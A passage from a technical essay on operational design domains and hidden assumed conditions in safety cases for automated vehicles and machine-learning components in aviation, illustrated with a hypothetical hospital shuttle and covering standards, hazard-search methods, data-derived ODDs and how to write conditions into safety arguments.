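"Operational design domain" (ODD) means different things in aviation and the car industry, which can mislead anyone who moves between the two. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, uses the term for the conditions that apply to the part of the system containing the trained model. EASA calls the conditions for the whole system the "operational domain", which is roughly what a car maker means by ODD.

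EASA sets separate objectives for the whole system and its machine-learning part. For the whole system, the applicant should document a concept of operations, which describes who will use the system and how, along with its operational domain and its specific limitations and assumptions. For the machine-learning part, the applicant should define the parameters of the operational design domain (ODD) and trace them to their counterparts in the operational domain, where these exist. The ODD has to be described in more detail than the operational domain, because engineers use it to decide what training data to collect and to check whether the data are complete and representative. It needs both ranges and distributions, meaning how often each value occurs.

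In aviation, the shuttle's limit of "rain of up to 2.5 mm an hour" would go in the operational domain. The ODD of its camera software might instead give the range of image contrast that such rain produces and how common each level is. A reviewer who saw only the rain limit could not tell whether the training images covered it.

EASA explicitly mentions assumptions, which few of the road rules do, but its text is guidance. Werner and colleagues note that aviation has no certification process yet for AI-based systems, and that EASA does not specify how to meet its objectives. They proposed a table-based method and tried it on software that uses neural networks to compress the large data tables behind a collision warning system for pilots. Their ODD was more detailed than those earlier teams had written for the same use. More detail makes a description easier to check against data, but the trial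 did not test whether it makes the system safer.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, has a similar two-level scheme. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies it to software that detects stop signs. The developer defines an "input space" in two parts. One describes the world the vehicle drives in, as an ODD laid out according to ISO 34503. The other describes the data, such as the size and resolution of the camera images.

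The developer must also tell the team building the whole vehicle about any part of the input space where the software does not meet its safety requirements. This is the most useful requirement in the specification for anyone worried about unwritten conditions, because it makes engineers write down where the system fails as well as where it works. The vehicle team can then add a safeguard or narrow the ODD.

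A precise requirement can still depend on conditions it doesn't state. In Hawkins's example, the software must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 m of it. The 80 m depends on assumptions about the vehicle's top speed and its worst-case braking. Ignoring reaction time, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² can stop within 80 m from about 90 km/h. On ice, where it might brake at only 1 m/s², it can stop within that distance only from about 45 km/h. Someone who reuses the software in a faster car or a colder country needs to know those two assumptions as much as the 80 m.

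### The rules compared

The table leaves out the UN, British and American texts, which are still in draft or under revision.

| Text | Who writes the conditions | How fine they are | Who sees them | What happens outside them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The manufacturer, who justifies them to the authority | Seven named kinds, with no set grades | The owner, operators and authorities, through the manual | The vehicle stops in the safest possible place and warns any operator |
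| China's GB/T 45312-2025 | The manufacturer, against a fixed list | Graded in numbers for weather, and down to manhole covers | Partly meant to inform consumers | The system refuses to start or exits safely |
| EASA's guidance | The applicant for approval | Broad for the system, with ranges and distributions for the machine-learning part | The authority, with a description from the users' viewpoint | The applicant describes the fallback in written scenarios |
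| ISO/PAS 8800 | The developer of the AI part, starting from the vehicle's ODD | Increasingly fine as development goes on | The team building the whole vehicle | That team adds safeguards where the AI part falls short |

In every row, the company seeking approval, or its supplier, writes the conditions. This is reasonable, since nobody else knows the system as well, but it means the reviewer starts from the developer's view of what matters. China's list limits this most, because someone other than the developer wrote the questions.

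### What approval leaves open

A complete statement of the operating conditions does not establish that the vehicle is safe within them. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) argues that EU approval never establishes this either, because regulators cannot fully inspect an automated driving system or verify in a laboratory how it will behave in real traffic. According to Eriksson, the EU has responded by using ODDs to limit where such systems drive, testing the behaviour of the whole system in chosen scenarios instead of examining how each component works, and relying on road tests and surveillance after launch. In Eriksson's view, this approach removes the boundary between testing and deployment and enrols the public in an experiment. The uncertainty remains after approval, and regulators and manufacturers manage it by continually adjusting the rules and the technology.

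In its regulation, the European Commission suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours, as one possible target. To be 95% confident of meeting a target rate p from driving alone, a manufacturer needs about 3/p hours without a death, which here is 30 million hours. One vehicle running 16 hours a day would take about 5,100 years to drive that long. A fleet of 1,500, the yearly limit for most vehicle types, would take almost three and a half years, and those vehicles would already have to be in service. So the manufacturer has to argue from simulations, scenarios and less serious events, and some uncertainty will remain at launch.

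Eriksson's conclusion is less convincing as a criticism of the EU in particular. A regulator who demanded that kind of statistical proof before launch would never approve anything, and the public already shares the road with human drivers nobody has tested to that standard. Manufacturers must also provide substantial evidence before launch, including physical tests and a comparison with manual driving in each relevant scenario. A narrow ODD limits how many people face the remaining uncertainty and in what weather, though it does not remove it.

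If part of the proof has to come after launch, engineers also need the stated conditions to interpret the data. Seven failures in the shuttle's first year would just meet its target. If five of them happened in heavier rain, the developer should change the rain limit or how the shuttle enforces it, but if they were spread evenly, the problem is something other than rain. The European Commission requires the vehicle to record the date, time, position, software version and, as appropriate, the reason for each minimal risk manoeuvre. It does not require the vehicle to record the weather, so unless rain was the recorded reason, the developer would have to look up the weather afterwards.

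## Finding the conditions engineers assume

A regulator can make a developer write down its operating conditions, but the developer has to find them first. The hardest to find are those nobody has thought about, like the hospital's hedge. A developer can look for them by questioning people, analysing recorded data and studying what goes wrong in service. These methods work better if the search starts from a particular safety requirement.

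### Working outwards from a requirement

The software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out the logic of this search in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997). Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, write their relation as

D, S ⊨ R

R is the requirement, what people want to be true in the world. S is the specification, which describes what the machine must do. D is the set of domain assumptions, facts about the surroundings that hold whether or not anyone builds the machine. The symbol ⊨ means that whenever D and S are true, R must be true. Zave describes the paper as showing that the environment is "the only thing" that matters for requirements.

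Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, gives the example of a lock that should admit only authorised people. The lock can only detect a password, so unlocking the door for a valid one is enough only if authorised people remember their passwords and keep them secret. A lock that meets its specification may therefore be enough in an office, but not in a care home where residents share passwords because they keep forgetting them.

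At the hospital, one requirement is that the moving shuttle never hits anyone on the crossing. Suppose the specification requires the software to command braking at 4 m/s² half a second after the sensors detect a person within 3 m of the shuttle's path. From 20 km/h, the shuttle then stops 1.9 seconds after detection. A person walking at 1.4 m/s takes 2.1 seconds to cover the 3 m, so the shuttle has stopped by the time they reach its path.

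That looks sufficient. To find what it depends on, the developer can go through the calculation and imagine each part of it false:

- The 1.9 seconds depends on grip. On ice, where the shuttle might manage only 1 m/s², stopping takes about 6 seconds.
- The 2.1 seconds depends on people walking. A nurse who runs to an emergency at 4 m/s covers the 3 m in 0.75 seconds.
- The clock starts when the sensors detect the person, and they cannot do that through a hedge.

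A developer can easily satisfy the relation by assuming too much. If D includes "nobody ever steps into the road", the requirement follows no matter what the shuttle does. So the developer also has to check that D is true, which Easterbrook treats as a separate task from checking the logic.

The shuttle's main claim is about a rate, fewer than one failure per 10,000 trips, so D has to include how often conditions occur. For an all-weather service, "no more than 13 trips a day in heavier rain" is therefore an assumed condition too.

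### Questioning people

Reviewing a specification line by line reveals only conditions related to what it mentions, so developers also need prompts from other sources. Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang (2024), in *Comprehensive Multi-Environment Operational Design Domain Taxonomy for Intelligent Systems Safety Design*, merged the published lists of ODD attributes for road vehicles. The short version of the merged list has 35 attributes in six groups, covering infrastructure, operating constraints, objects, connectivity, weather and zones, plus a few extras. It includes remote fleet management and obstacles to radio signals, which engineers are less likely to think of unaided than rain or road surfaces.

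A team can take each attribute and ask what would happen if there were more of it, less of it or none at all. This adapts a technique called HAZOP (hazard and operability study). The international standard *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* describes how a team applies "guide words" such as "more", "less" and "no" to a design to find departures from what the designers intended. For the shuttle, "more construction zones" would prompt the team to consider the new hospital wing, whose builders will move a kerb that the route map shows in its old place, and "no traffic signals" would prompt them to consider a power cut.

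A fourth prompt, "at the same time", finds the most conditions but takes the longest. Applying the other three prompts to 35 attributes produces 105 questions, which take about five hours at three minutes each. The fourth applies to pairs of attributes, and all 595 pairs would take about 30 hours. A team can shorten this by choosing pairs that share a cause or a resource. A power cut like San Francisco's involves both. The shuttle's one remote worker can answer 30 requests an hour at two minutes each, so the service depends on receiving no more than that.

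The UK Ministry of Defence counts the participation of operating staff as an advantage of HAZOP. A HAZOP team can only vary things that are on its list, so the technique can miss hazardous deviations from the design intent, although the Ministry holds that it should identify all of them. Al-Shareefy and colleagues relied on engineering judgement for whatever the published lists left out.

Attribute lists are also weak on the assumptions that people make or that are built into other systems. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) covers these better. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) includes flawed assumptions and human confusion among the causes of harm that STPA can help anticipate. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, diagram who or what controls what, look for commands that could be unsafe, and work out how each could come about.

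Every controller in the diagram, human or software, acts on a model of what it controls. Thomas (2018) calls this model "beliefs". In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) derive it from the controller's responsibilities. For example, an aircraft's automatic brakes must engage on landing, so the brake controller needs to detect that the aircraft has landed. It might do this using switches that close when the wheels bear the aircraft's weight. The design then assumes that those switches close on every landing.

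The handbook gives four ways a command can be unsafe: the controller fails to give it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time. Analysts have to state the context that makes the command unsafe. A brake command, for example, is dangerous during a normal take-off but necessary after landing. The stated context helps identify assumed conditions, because the design assumes either that this context will not arise or that the controller will recognise it.

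At the hospital, the remote worker can tell a stopped shuttle to go. If the worker never sends the command, the shuttle blocks the road. If the worker sends it while a car is approaching, the shuttle may drive into the car's path. The command can also come too late. The worker believes the junction is clear because the video shows no car there, but if the video is three seconds old, a car that was 25 m away at 30 km/h has already arrived. So the safety argument depends on the delay in the video link, which an engineer thinking only about the vehicle might never consider.

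Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for the last step of STPA, partly so that reviewers can find gaps. But the STPA diagram does not usually show purely physical or geometric relationships, as Leveson and Thomas acknowledge. A hedge standing between a sensor and a pedestrian is one example. Analysts could still find the hedge later, when they ask why the sensor might fail to report somebody, but nothing in the diagram would lead them to it.

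Questioning of any kind also misses what people think is too obvious to mention. Modern Analyst's *Revealing Invisible Requirements* makes this point about software customers, who expect things they have never asked for, while developers may assume something different. Gardeners invited to the meeting have no reason to bring up the hedge, so somebody has to ask them what they do along the route and what would change if they stopped.

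### Deriving the conditions from data

Recorded data can include conditions that people forget to mention. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center derive an ODD directly from records of operation. Each record is a point whose coordinates are the measured conditions, such as rainfall and speed. The team sets some records aside for later and merges those whose differences are too small for the instruments to measure, so an hour parked in drizzle does not count as thousands of separate pieces of evidence.

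The software then centres a kernel on each remaining record. A kernel is a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. For record i it is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ · Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / sᵢₖ²)

where x is the condition in question, k runs over the measured quantities and sᵢₖ is the width of the kernel. The width comes from how closely the records lie together. Apart from a small minimum value, it is

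sᵢₖ² ≈ m² · ln N · exp(−dᵢₖ / m)

where N is the number of records, m is the median distance from a record to its nearest neighbour, and dᵢₖ is record i's own distance to its nearest neighbour, measured along quantity k. An isolated record therefore gets a narrow kernel and supports only conditions very close to it. The kernels combine into one score, the affinity:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

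Suppose the shuttle has only two records, made in rain of 1.0 and 1.5 mm an hour, and each kernel is 0.5 mm an hour wide. Rain of 2.0 mm an hour is two widths from the first record and one width from the second, so the kernels give 0.14 and 0.61. The affinity is then 1 − 0.86 × 0.39 = 0.66. For rain of 3.0 mm an hour, the affinity is about 0.01.

If somebody has marked records as outside the ODD, the software narrows the most influential kernels until the affinity at every such record is below a chosen limit. Finally, it uses the records that the team set aside to set a threshold, and conditions that score at or above it count as inside. With 99 set-aside records and a tolerance of 10%, the threshold is their tenth-lowest score, so a future record from the same source has at most a 10% chance of falling outside by mistake.

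Christensen and colleagues first tried this on regions they had defined themselves. In a Monte Carlo test, which uses random samples, the true ODD was a square with one corner cut off. They drew between 3 and 10,000 records inside it and checked 100,000 random points from a larger square. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every point inside the ODD scores higher than every point outside. The area was 0.73 with 5 records, 0.95 with 50 and 0.999 with 10,000.

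As records accumulated, the derived region spread further past the true edge with fixed widths, from 1.0 to 3.4 units, but with the rule for setting widths, the overspill shrank to 0.1. The choice of threshold also affects accuracy, especially with more quantities. In a test with five quantities and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the method accepted 86% of the points outside the true region. With thresholds set from held-back records, it excluded at least 93% of outside points across several test regions, including that one.

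The realistic test used experimental neural-network software that warns pilots of collisions. One version advises them to climb or descend, and the other advises them to turn. Christensen and colleagues had 622,110 recorded states for the vertical version and 385,925 for the horizontal one, and they knew the true ODD of each. More than 99% of the test points that the method accepted were inside the true ODD. But at the 10% tolerance, it recognised only 59% of the points inside the ODD for the vertical version and 46% for the horizontal one. The 10% applies to future records that resemble the existing ones, which left large parts of both ODDs empty.

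The team also removed the vertical data's records from a dangerous region where the other aircraft is within 300 feet in height and at most 8 seconds from closest approach. The simplest alternative method, which draws the tightest convex shape around all the records, wrongly accepted 55% of test points in the gap. The kernels accepted 4%, or 0.6% after the team marked the removed records as outside.

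These are good results for reconstructing where a system has operated, but they don't show where it is safe. Christensen and colleagues say that a derived ODD includes unsafe conditions that are in the records and excludes safe ones that are not. If nobody stopped it, the shuttle would make about 7,300 trips a year in heavier rain, enough to put heavier rain inside a derived ODD even though failures are 16 times as common there.

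The method drops any quantity that never varies in the data. This is a worse problem for finding assumed conditions, because an assumed condition is often one that has always held so far. In the aviation data, the other aircraft was flying level in every record for the vertical version. The team left its climb rate out of the calculation because a constant value cannot help to separate one condition from another. The paper lists the fixed value among its parameter ranges, but the derived ODD has no limit on how fast the other aircraft may climb. It could accept an encounter with an aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet a minute, which appears nowhere in the data.

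A developer can find some of these assumptions by comparing the written ODD with the recorded data. If the ODD includes conditions with no records, the developer is assuming that the system copes in them. The developer can also list every recorded quantity that never changed, and then ask what else stayed constant without anyone measuring it. At the hospital, for example, every record might come from a shuttle whose sensors the night staff had just cleaned.

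### Learning from failures and workarounds

A failure is more direct evidence of a missing assumption than an ordinary record is. Bennaceur and colleagues looked for failures by testing an automatic braking system in a driving simulator while software varied the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction. The car failed to brake properly in some scenarios with small children, people crossing from left to right, or bad weather.

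They then sort the failures. Some occur in conditions that the system should handle. Others, such as those in extreme fog, show that the ODD's limits were not clear enough. In terms of Zave and Jackson's relation, the developer can repair the specification, refine the requirement or write the missing assumption into D. The last usually takes the least work, so it is open to abuse. A developer could respond to the failures with children by writing "no children" into the ODD, but an ODD that excludes children is useless at a hospital. It is safer to decide, before looking at the failures, which conditions the service must handle.

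Real operation produces records of near misses and interventions that a simulator lacks. Near misses show where a margin was thinner than the designers thought. If the shuttle's trial log shows a cluster of emergency stops at one crossing in June, an engineer who visits will find the hedge in full growth. Interventions show where a person used knowledge that the software lacked. For example, the remote worker might repeatedly have to move the shuttle out of the way of ambulances, whose drivers expect it to pull over as other vehicles do because nobody has told them that it won't.

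Workarounds are the easiest to miss because they solve the problem for the user. Nurses might press the shuttle's emergency stop to give frail patients time to sit down. In doing so, they have found a condition the engineers assumed, that every passenger is seated before the shuttle moves. But the stops look like false alarms in the log, and an engineer may be tempted to make the button harder to press. If the nurses stopped intervening, braking at 4 m/s² could throw a standing patient to the floor.

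Collecting these records requires running the service, which carries some risk. The records also contain few rare events. If a power cut hits the campus once in five years on average, a one-year trial has only an 18% chance of including one. Staff may not report a workaround that breaks a rule, or may no longer notice that they are using it. Their experience may also fail to reach anyone who acts on it, as when Uber's test operators routinely encountered pedestrians away from crosswalks before the Tempe crash.

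### Ten conditions for the shuttle

Together these searches could give the shuttle's developer the following list.

| | Assumed condition | How the developer could find it | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rain stays at or below 2.5 mm an hour | Attribute list, "more" | Failures rise from 0.5 to 8 per 10,000 trips |
| 2 | The road is free of ice | The braking calculation | Stopping takes about 6 seconds instead of 1.9 |
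| 3 | The hedge never hides a person within 3 m of the shuttle's path | Near misses | The shuttle starts braking too late |
| 4 | People approach the crossing at walking pace | The braking calculation | A runner reaches the path before the shuttle stops |
| 5 | Every passenger is seated before the shuttle moves | Workarounds | Hard braking throws patients to the floor |
| 6 | A remote worker is always on duty and gets at most 30 requests an hour | Attribute list, "at the same time" | Shuttles queue and block junctions |
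| 7 | Video reaches the remote worker within one second | STPA | The worker sends a shuttle into traffic |
| 8 | Ambulance drivers know that the shuttle will not pull over | Interventions | An ambulance loses time or swerves round it |
| 9 | The road matches version 3 of the route map | Attribute list, "more" | The shuttle steers by a kerb that has moved |
| 10 | Night staff clean the sensors before each day's service | Quantities that never varied | The sensors detect people late or not at all |

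Only the first three and the ninth concern the weather or the road and its surroundings. The other six concern people and equipment, and a developer who started from a typical ODD description could easily miss most of them. None of these searches is likely to reveal inputs that the shuttle's vision software handles badly for reasons people cannot see.

### When to stop looking

No search can show that such a list is complete, and Bennaceur and colleagues make no such claim for theirs. A developer still needs a reason to stop. One workable rule borrows a method that biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Two teams search separately and count only conditions that would break a safety requirement if they were false. If one team finds a conditions, the other finds b, and c of them are on both lists, the estimated total is

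a · b / c

Suppose one team finds eight of the shuttle's conditions and the other finds seven, with five in common. Together they have found ten, and the estimated total is 8 × 7 / 5 = 11.2, so they have probably missed about one. The developer chooses a limit in advance, say two, and stops searching when the estimated number of missing conditions falls below it.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the lists had only four conditions in common, the teams would have found 11 of an estimated 14 and would have to keep looking.

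The rule's main weakness is that it assumes the teams search independently. Two groups of engineers from the same company will tend to think of the same conditions and overlook the same ones. If all seven conditions on the shorter list were also on the longer one, the estimate would be 8 × 7 / 7 = 8, the number the teams had already found, however many both had missed. It helps to choose teams with little in common, such as the developer's engineers and a group of porters, nurses and gardeners. Their lists will overlap less, which pushes the estimate up and keeps them looking for longer. But if everyone on the campus thinks a condition is too obvious to mention, it will be on neither list and the estimate will not include it.

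## Writing the conditions into the argument

Most of the ten conditions on the shuttle's list are still too vague for a reviewer to check. For example, "The road is free of ice" doesn't specify which stretch of road, how to detect ice, or who has to check. A checkable condition specifies a quantity, its allowed range, how to measure it, who is responsible for it, and what happens if it leaves that range.

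### Rewriting "operates in light rain"

Two people can apply a phrase like "light rain" differently. ISO puts light rain below 2.5 mm an hour, and requires an objective measurement for every attribute in an ODD. ASAM, which sets standards for the car industry's development software, has a concept paper on OpenODD, a language for ODDs. In one of the paper's examples, heavy rain means more than 5 mm an hour with drops over 1 mm across, so 8 mm an hour of fine drops would not be heavy. ASAM makes units compulsory and separates the label ("rain, yes or no") from the measured quantities.

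Even "up to 2.5 mm an hour" is incomplete without an averaging period, because rain comes in bursts. If it rains at 15 mm an hour for one minute of an otherwise dry hour, the average is 0.25 mm an hour over the full hour, well within the limit, but 7.5 mm an hour over the two minutes that include the burst, which is above it. ISO lets manufacturers include a duration in a limit, such as up to two minutes of heavy rainfall. Spray reaches the shuttle's sensors immediately, so its developer should average over a short period, say two minutes.

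The instrument then has to suit that period. A gauge that counts rain in steps of 0.2 mm is too coarse to use over two minutes, because a single step corresponds to 6 mm an hour. With steps of 0.01 mm, each step corresponds to 0.3 mm an hour. A reading of 2.4 mm an hour could then mean a true rate of almost 2.7, so the alarm has to sound at 2.4.

The table rewrites three of the shuttle's conditions in this form.

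| Quantity | Range | How measured | Who is responsible | If it leaves the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall, averaged over the last two minutes | Up to 2.5 mm an hour | Gauge at the depot with 0.01 mm steps and an alarm at 2.4 | The remote worker on duty | Shuttles stop at the next safe place, and the claimed failure rate no longer applies |
| Height of the hedge within 15 m of the crossing | Up to 70 cm | A marked stick, every two weeks from April to October | The head gardener | Shuttles pass the crossing at walking pace until somebody trims the hedge |
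| Requests to the remote worker in any hour | Up to 30 | The request log | The shift supervisor | The supervisor takes shuttles off the route |

ISO leaves the role of the driver or dispatcher out of the ODD definition, so the developer has to add the fourth column. This is worthwhile because it exposes entries that nobody has agreed to; for example, the head gardener may never have heard of the shuttle's safety case.

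The measuring interval needs a reason too. If the gardeners trim the hedge to 50 cm and it grows by at most 5 cm a week, it takes at least four weeks to reach the limit, so they can miss one inspection without breaking the condition.

Some conditions are hard to express in measurable terms, such as "Ambulance drivers know that the shuttle will not pull over." The developer could require every driver on the roster to attend a briefing and check the training records, but a driver who attended may have forgotten. The entry should state both the condition the developer depends on and the substitute it can measure.

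### What silence means

A developer can list the conditions the ODD allows or the conditions it forbids. A list of allowed conditions, which ASAM calls restrictive, leaves anything unlisted outside the ODD, while a list of forbidden conditions, which ASAM calls permissive, leaves anything unlisted inside it.

If the shuttle's safety case mentions rain but not ice, a permissive reading puts icy roads inside the stated conditions and a restrictive reading puts them outside. A reviewer who doesn't know which reading applies cannot tell whether the developer's safety claim covers the frosty morning described in the first section.

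ASAM recommends the restrictive rule for the ODD as a whole, because developers cannot design a vehicle for conditions they did not foresee. This is the better default for a safety case, but it is unworkable if taken literally. The developer would have to list even wind, fallen leaves and pigeons, because the shuttle would leave its ODD whenever it met an unlisted condition.

*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which adapts ODDs to farm machinery, proposes a compromise. The list as a whole is restrictive, but mentioning an attribute includes everything beneath it except what the developer excludes. ISO has a similar rule for predefined sub-attributes. It also has one for zones, under which everything inside a named zone belongs to the ODD unless the developer explicitly excludes it. A developer who names "the hospital campus" as a zone therefore includes its overgrown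 hedge and building site. It is much safer to write "the hospital campus, except the road beside the new wing."

An ODD should always state numerical ranges explicitly. ASAM gives the example of a permissive ODD that omits lane width and so covers lanes 1.5 m wide, too narrow for most vehicles. A restrictive list excludes unforeseen conditions on paper, but the shuttle will still drive into them if no sensor or person is monitoring for them.

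### Conditions that depend on each other

The simplest list gives each quantity its own range, such as rain from 0 to 2.5 mm an hour and speed from 0 to 20 km/h. Such a list also permits the heaviest rain at the highest speed, which may be unsafe.

In the shuttle's case the braking calculation shows whether they are. A person d metres from the shuttle's path who walks at speed u reaches it after d/u seconds. If the shuttle brakes at a after a delay of r, it stops in time only if its speed v satisfies

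v ≤ a · (d/u − r)

With d = 3 m, u = 1.4 m/s, r = 0.5 s and dry-road braking of 4 m/s², the limit is 23.7 km/h, so 20 km/h is safe. If a wet road allows only 3 m/s², the limit falls to 17.7 km/h, and a shuttle going 20 km/h stops about 0.2 seconds too late.

The developer could cap the speed at 17 km/h all year, but then the 6 km route would take 21 minutes instead of 18 even when the road is dry. A conditional entry avoids this by allowing up to 20 km/h on a dry road and 17 km/h on a wet one. ISO requires developers to define such relationships, and gives the example of a vehicle limited to 70 km/h without rain and 40 km/h with it.

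Deriving the rule also shows which quantity to measure. Braking depends on water on the road, which remains after the rain stops, so a rule based on rain gauge readings would let the shuttle speed up too early.

### Prose, tables and code

People can read an ODD set out in a table, but a computer can check thousands of test scenarios against an ODD only if it is written in a machine-readable format. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) tried writing ODDs this way in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, with Pkl, a configuration language developed by Apple.

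One template based on ISO's list of attributes gives each entry a type and, where appropriate, a permitted range. Lane width, for example, must be between 2.7 and 3.2, with a default of 2.7. The direction of travel must be left or right and has no default, so users have to choose. When the template's developers entered a speed limit of 31, above the maximum of 30, the software did not produce the operational design domain (ODD) and reported the value, the broken rule and its line number. The software can also draw a finished ODD as a tree diagram for human reviewers.

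This check catches slips that a tired reader would miss, but it only compares an entry with the template. A speed limit of 29 passes whether or not the vehicle can stop from that speed. The published excerpt also gives the speed without a unit, so 30 could mean km/h or mph. The defaults also make it harder to interpret what an ODD leaves out. Skoglund and colleagues call their ODD restrictive, but if a developer omits the lane width, the software fills in whatever the template's author chose. This is convenient for a test engineer, but in a safety case a default can become an assumption that nobody made on purpose.

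Skoglund and colleagues judged their method against eight criteria of their own and found that it fully met five but fell short on readability, traceability and support for testing. Pkl has no built-in version management, and translating ISO's terms into code without changing their meaning takes care.

Code can also contain logical errors. One example in ASAM's concept paper is supposed to hold a vehicle to 40 km/h in heavy fog. But in one of the two trial notations, a plain reading of the last line makes speeds up to 40 km/h suitable *except* in heavy fog. The line also uses a term that the example never defines. This was a draft, but specialists wrote it, and a hospital manager would be unlikely to spot the mistake.

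The strongest reason to write ODDs in code is that a program can compare them. ASAM compares a city's description of its streets with a vehicle's ODD. The city expects dense traffic, cyclists, fog and snow, none of which the vehicle can handle, so it is not permitted to drive itself there. The city also has traffic at 60 km/h, while the vehicle's ODD lists 50 km/h. ASAM explains that this difference alone is not a problem, because 50 km/h is the vehicle's own top speed and it may still cope with faster traffic. A program that compared the two speeds directly would raise a false alarm, so quantities must be named even more precisely in code than in prose.

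The finished OpenODD standard came out in April 2025. According to ASAM (2025), developers can write an ODD in one format and translate it into another, such as a spreadsheet. The shuttle's developer could therefore keep one master version, run checks on it and give the gardeners a table. That seems better than maintaining separate documents, which tend to become inconsistent.

### Passing the conditions down to the parts

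Engineers who build a vehicle's parts can't tell from the limits on the whole vehicle what each part has to handle. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes how to pass those limits down to the parts in aviation.

Engineers first write down every foreseeable condition in which the aircraft must work. They describe these conditions with environmental parameters such as air temperature, operational parameters such as altitude, and system health parameters, which specify whether the system must cope with wear or a failed sensor. (The shuttle's dirty sensors would belong under system health.) They give each parameter a range and, where relevant, a distribution.

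The engineers then allocate all or part of this domain to a subsystem. They pass it next to the "machine learning constituent" (the trained model and the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs) and finally to the model itself. At each level they refine the domain to reflect safety, the design and what is physically feasible. A part's ODD is often narrower than the domain above it, but engineers may make it wider to add robustness.

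In Kaakai and colleagues' example, the aircraft's domain is its flight envelope, the permitted combinations of altitude and Mach number (airspeed divided by the speed of sound). One subsystem uses machine learning during take-off.

| Level | Mach number | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Constituent, as specified | 0 to 0.4 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft |
| Constituent, as operated with cargo aircraft | 0 to 0.5 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft |
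| Model | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 15,000 ft |

The model's range starts at sea level because the engineers have too few records of take-offs below it. The constituent still has to handle those take-offs, so it must send their inputs to a function other than the model. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) likewise requires the input software, or the wider system, to ensure the constituent receives only inputs inside its defined domain. The estimator in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) has an ODD of 14 flight parameters and must mark its output as invalid whenever an input falls outside that domain.

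The row for cargo aircraft shows a limit that was wrong from the start, because heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Either the designers meant to exclude them and should have said so, or a requirement is missing and somebody will discover this in service. Ariane 5 broke up because of the same kind of mismatch, as the rocket flew faster than one of its components was designed for.

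A missing parameter is harder to detect than a wrong limit. The example describes take-off by altitude and Mach number but ignores air temperature. In warmer air the speed of sound is higher, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number. The model can then receive two values that look normal and give a response that suits a different situation. Kaakai and colleagues illustrate this with a shift between Mach 0.3 and Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft. The size of the shift is exaggerated, since temperature alone could cause it only in air at about 190 °C, but the mechanism is real. Monitoring may not catch the problem, because a system that could recognise such inputs would already be measuring the missing parameter. The remedy is to search thoroughly for parameters before training.

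Suppose the hospital shuttle's camera model was trained on plenty of rain in daylight but none after dark. The vehicle's ODD includes light rain at any hour of service, but the model's includes it only by day, so another sensor has to cover rain after dark. Unless someone writes this gap down, the vehicle team and the model team may each assume the other has covered it.

Altitude and Mach number are easy to pass down because they are numbers at every level, but camera images are much harder. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the domain. It also cites work that translated the ODD of a landing system into requirements on image characteristics, so this difficulty limits the method but does not rule it out. Showing that the data cover the resulting domain is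 a further problem. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), no comprehensive process yet shows that data are both complete and representative, as EASA requires.

### Context, assumption or claim

Each condition also goes into the safety argument as context, an assumption or a claim, and only a claim comes with evidence.

One condition may have to go in two places. "Rain of up to 2.5 mm an hour" defines which trips the developer is talking about. It cannot be false, so it is context. "The service does not run in heavier rain" can be false, so it has to be an assumption or a claim. In a first draft, the shuttle's developer might blur the two:

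- Claim: The shuttle has fewer than one safety-relevant failure per 10,000 trips.
  - Context: The shuttle operates in light rain.
  - Context: The sensors can see pedestrians at the crossing.
  - Context: Ambulance drivers know that the shuttle will not pull over.
  - Evidence: Log of the crossing tests.

A better version of the same fragment would be:

- Claim: On trips within the stated conditions, the shuttle has fewer than one safety-relevant failure per 10,000 trips.
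  - Context: "Stated conditions" means the entries in the conditions table, version 4, including rain of up to 2.5 mm an hour.
  - Assumption: Ambulance drivers know that the shuttle will not pull over. (Responsible: the ambulance service.)
  - Claim: The service does not run in rain above the limit.
    - Evidence: Gauge calibration records, and a comparison of the trip log with the rain log.
  - Claim: The sensors detect every person within 3 m of the shuttle's path at the crossing.
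    - Evidence: Crossing tests with the hedge at 70 cm, and the gardeners' inspection records.

The first draft's worst fault is that it presents a doubtful statement about pedestrians as context, although the whole claim depends on it. SCSC lists this among the common errors in safety arguments. In its example, an engineer claims a failure rate below one in a million a year and adds as context that the system has no common-mode failures, meaning that no single cause can disable several parts at once. The designers of Ariane 5's twin units believed much the same thing. SCSC would label the statement an assumption, which a reader would be more likely to question.

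Careful reviewers can miss the error. Graydon warns that if an engineer attaches a list of hazards as context, one reviewer may read it as a definition that needs no checking, while another may assume that somebody has already checked it for gaps.

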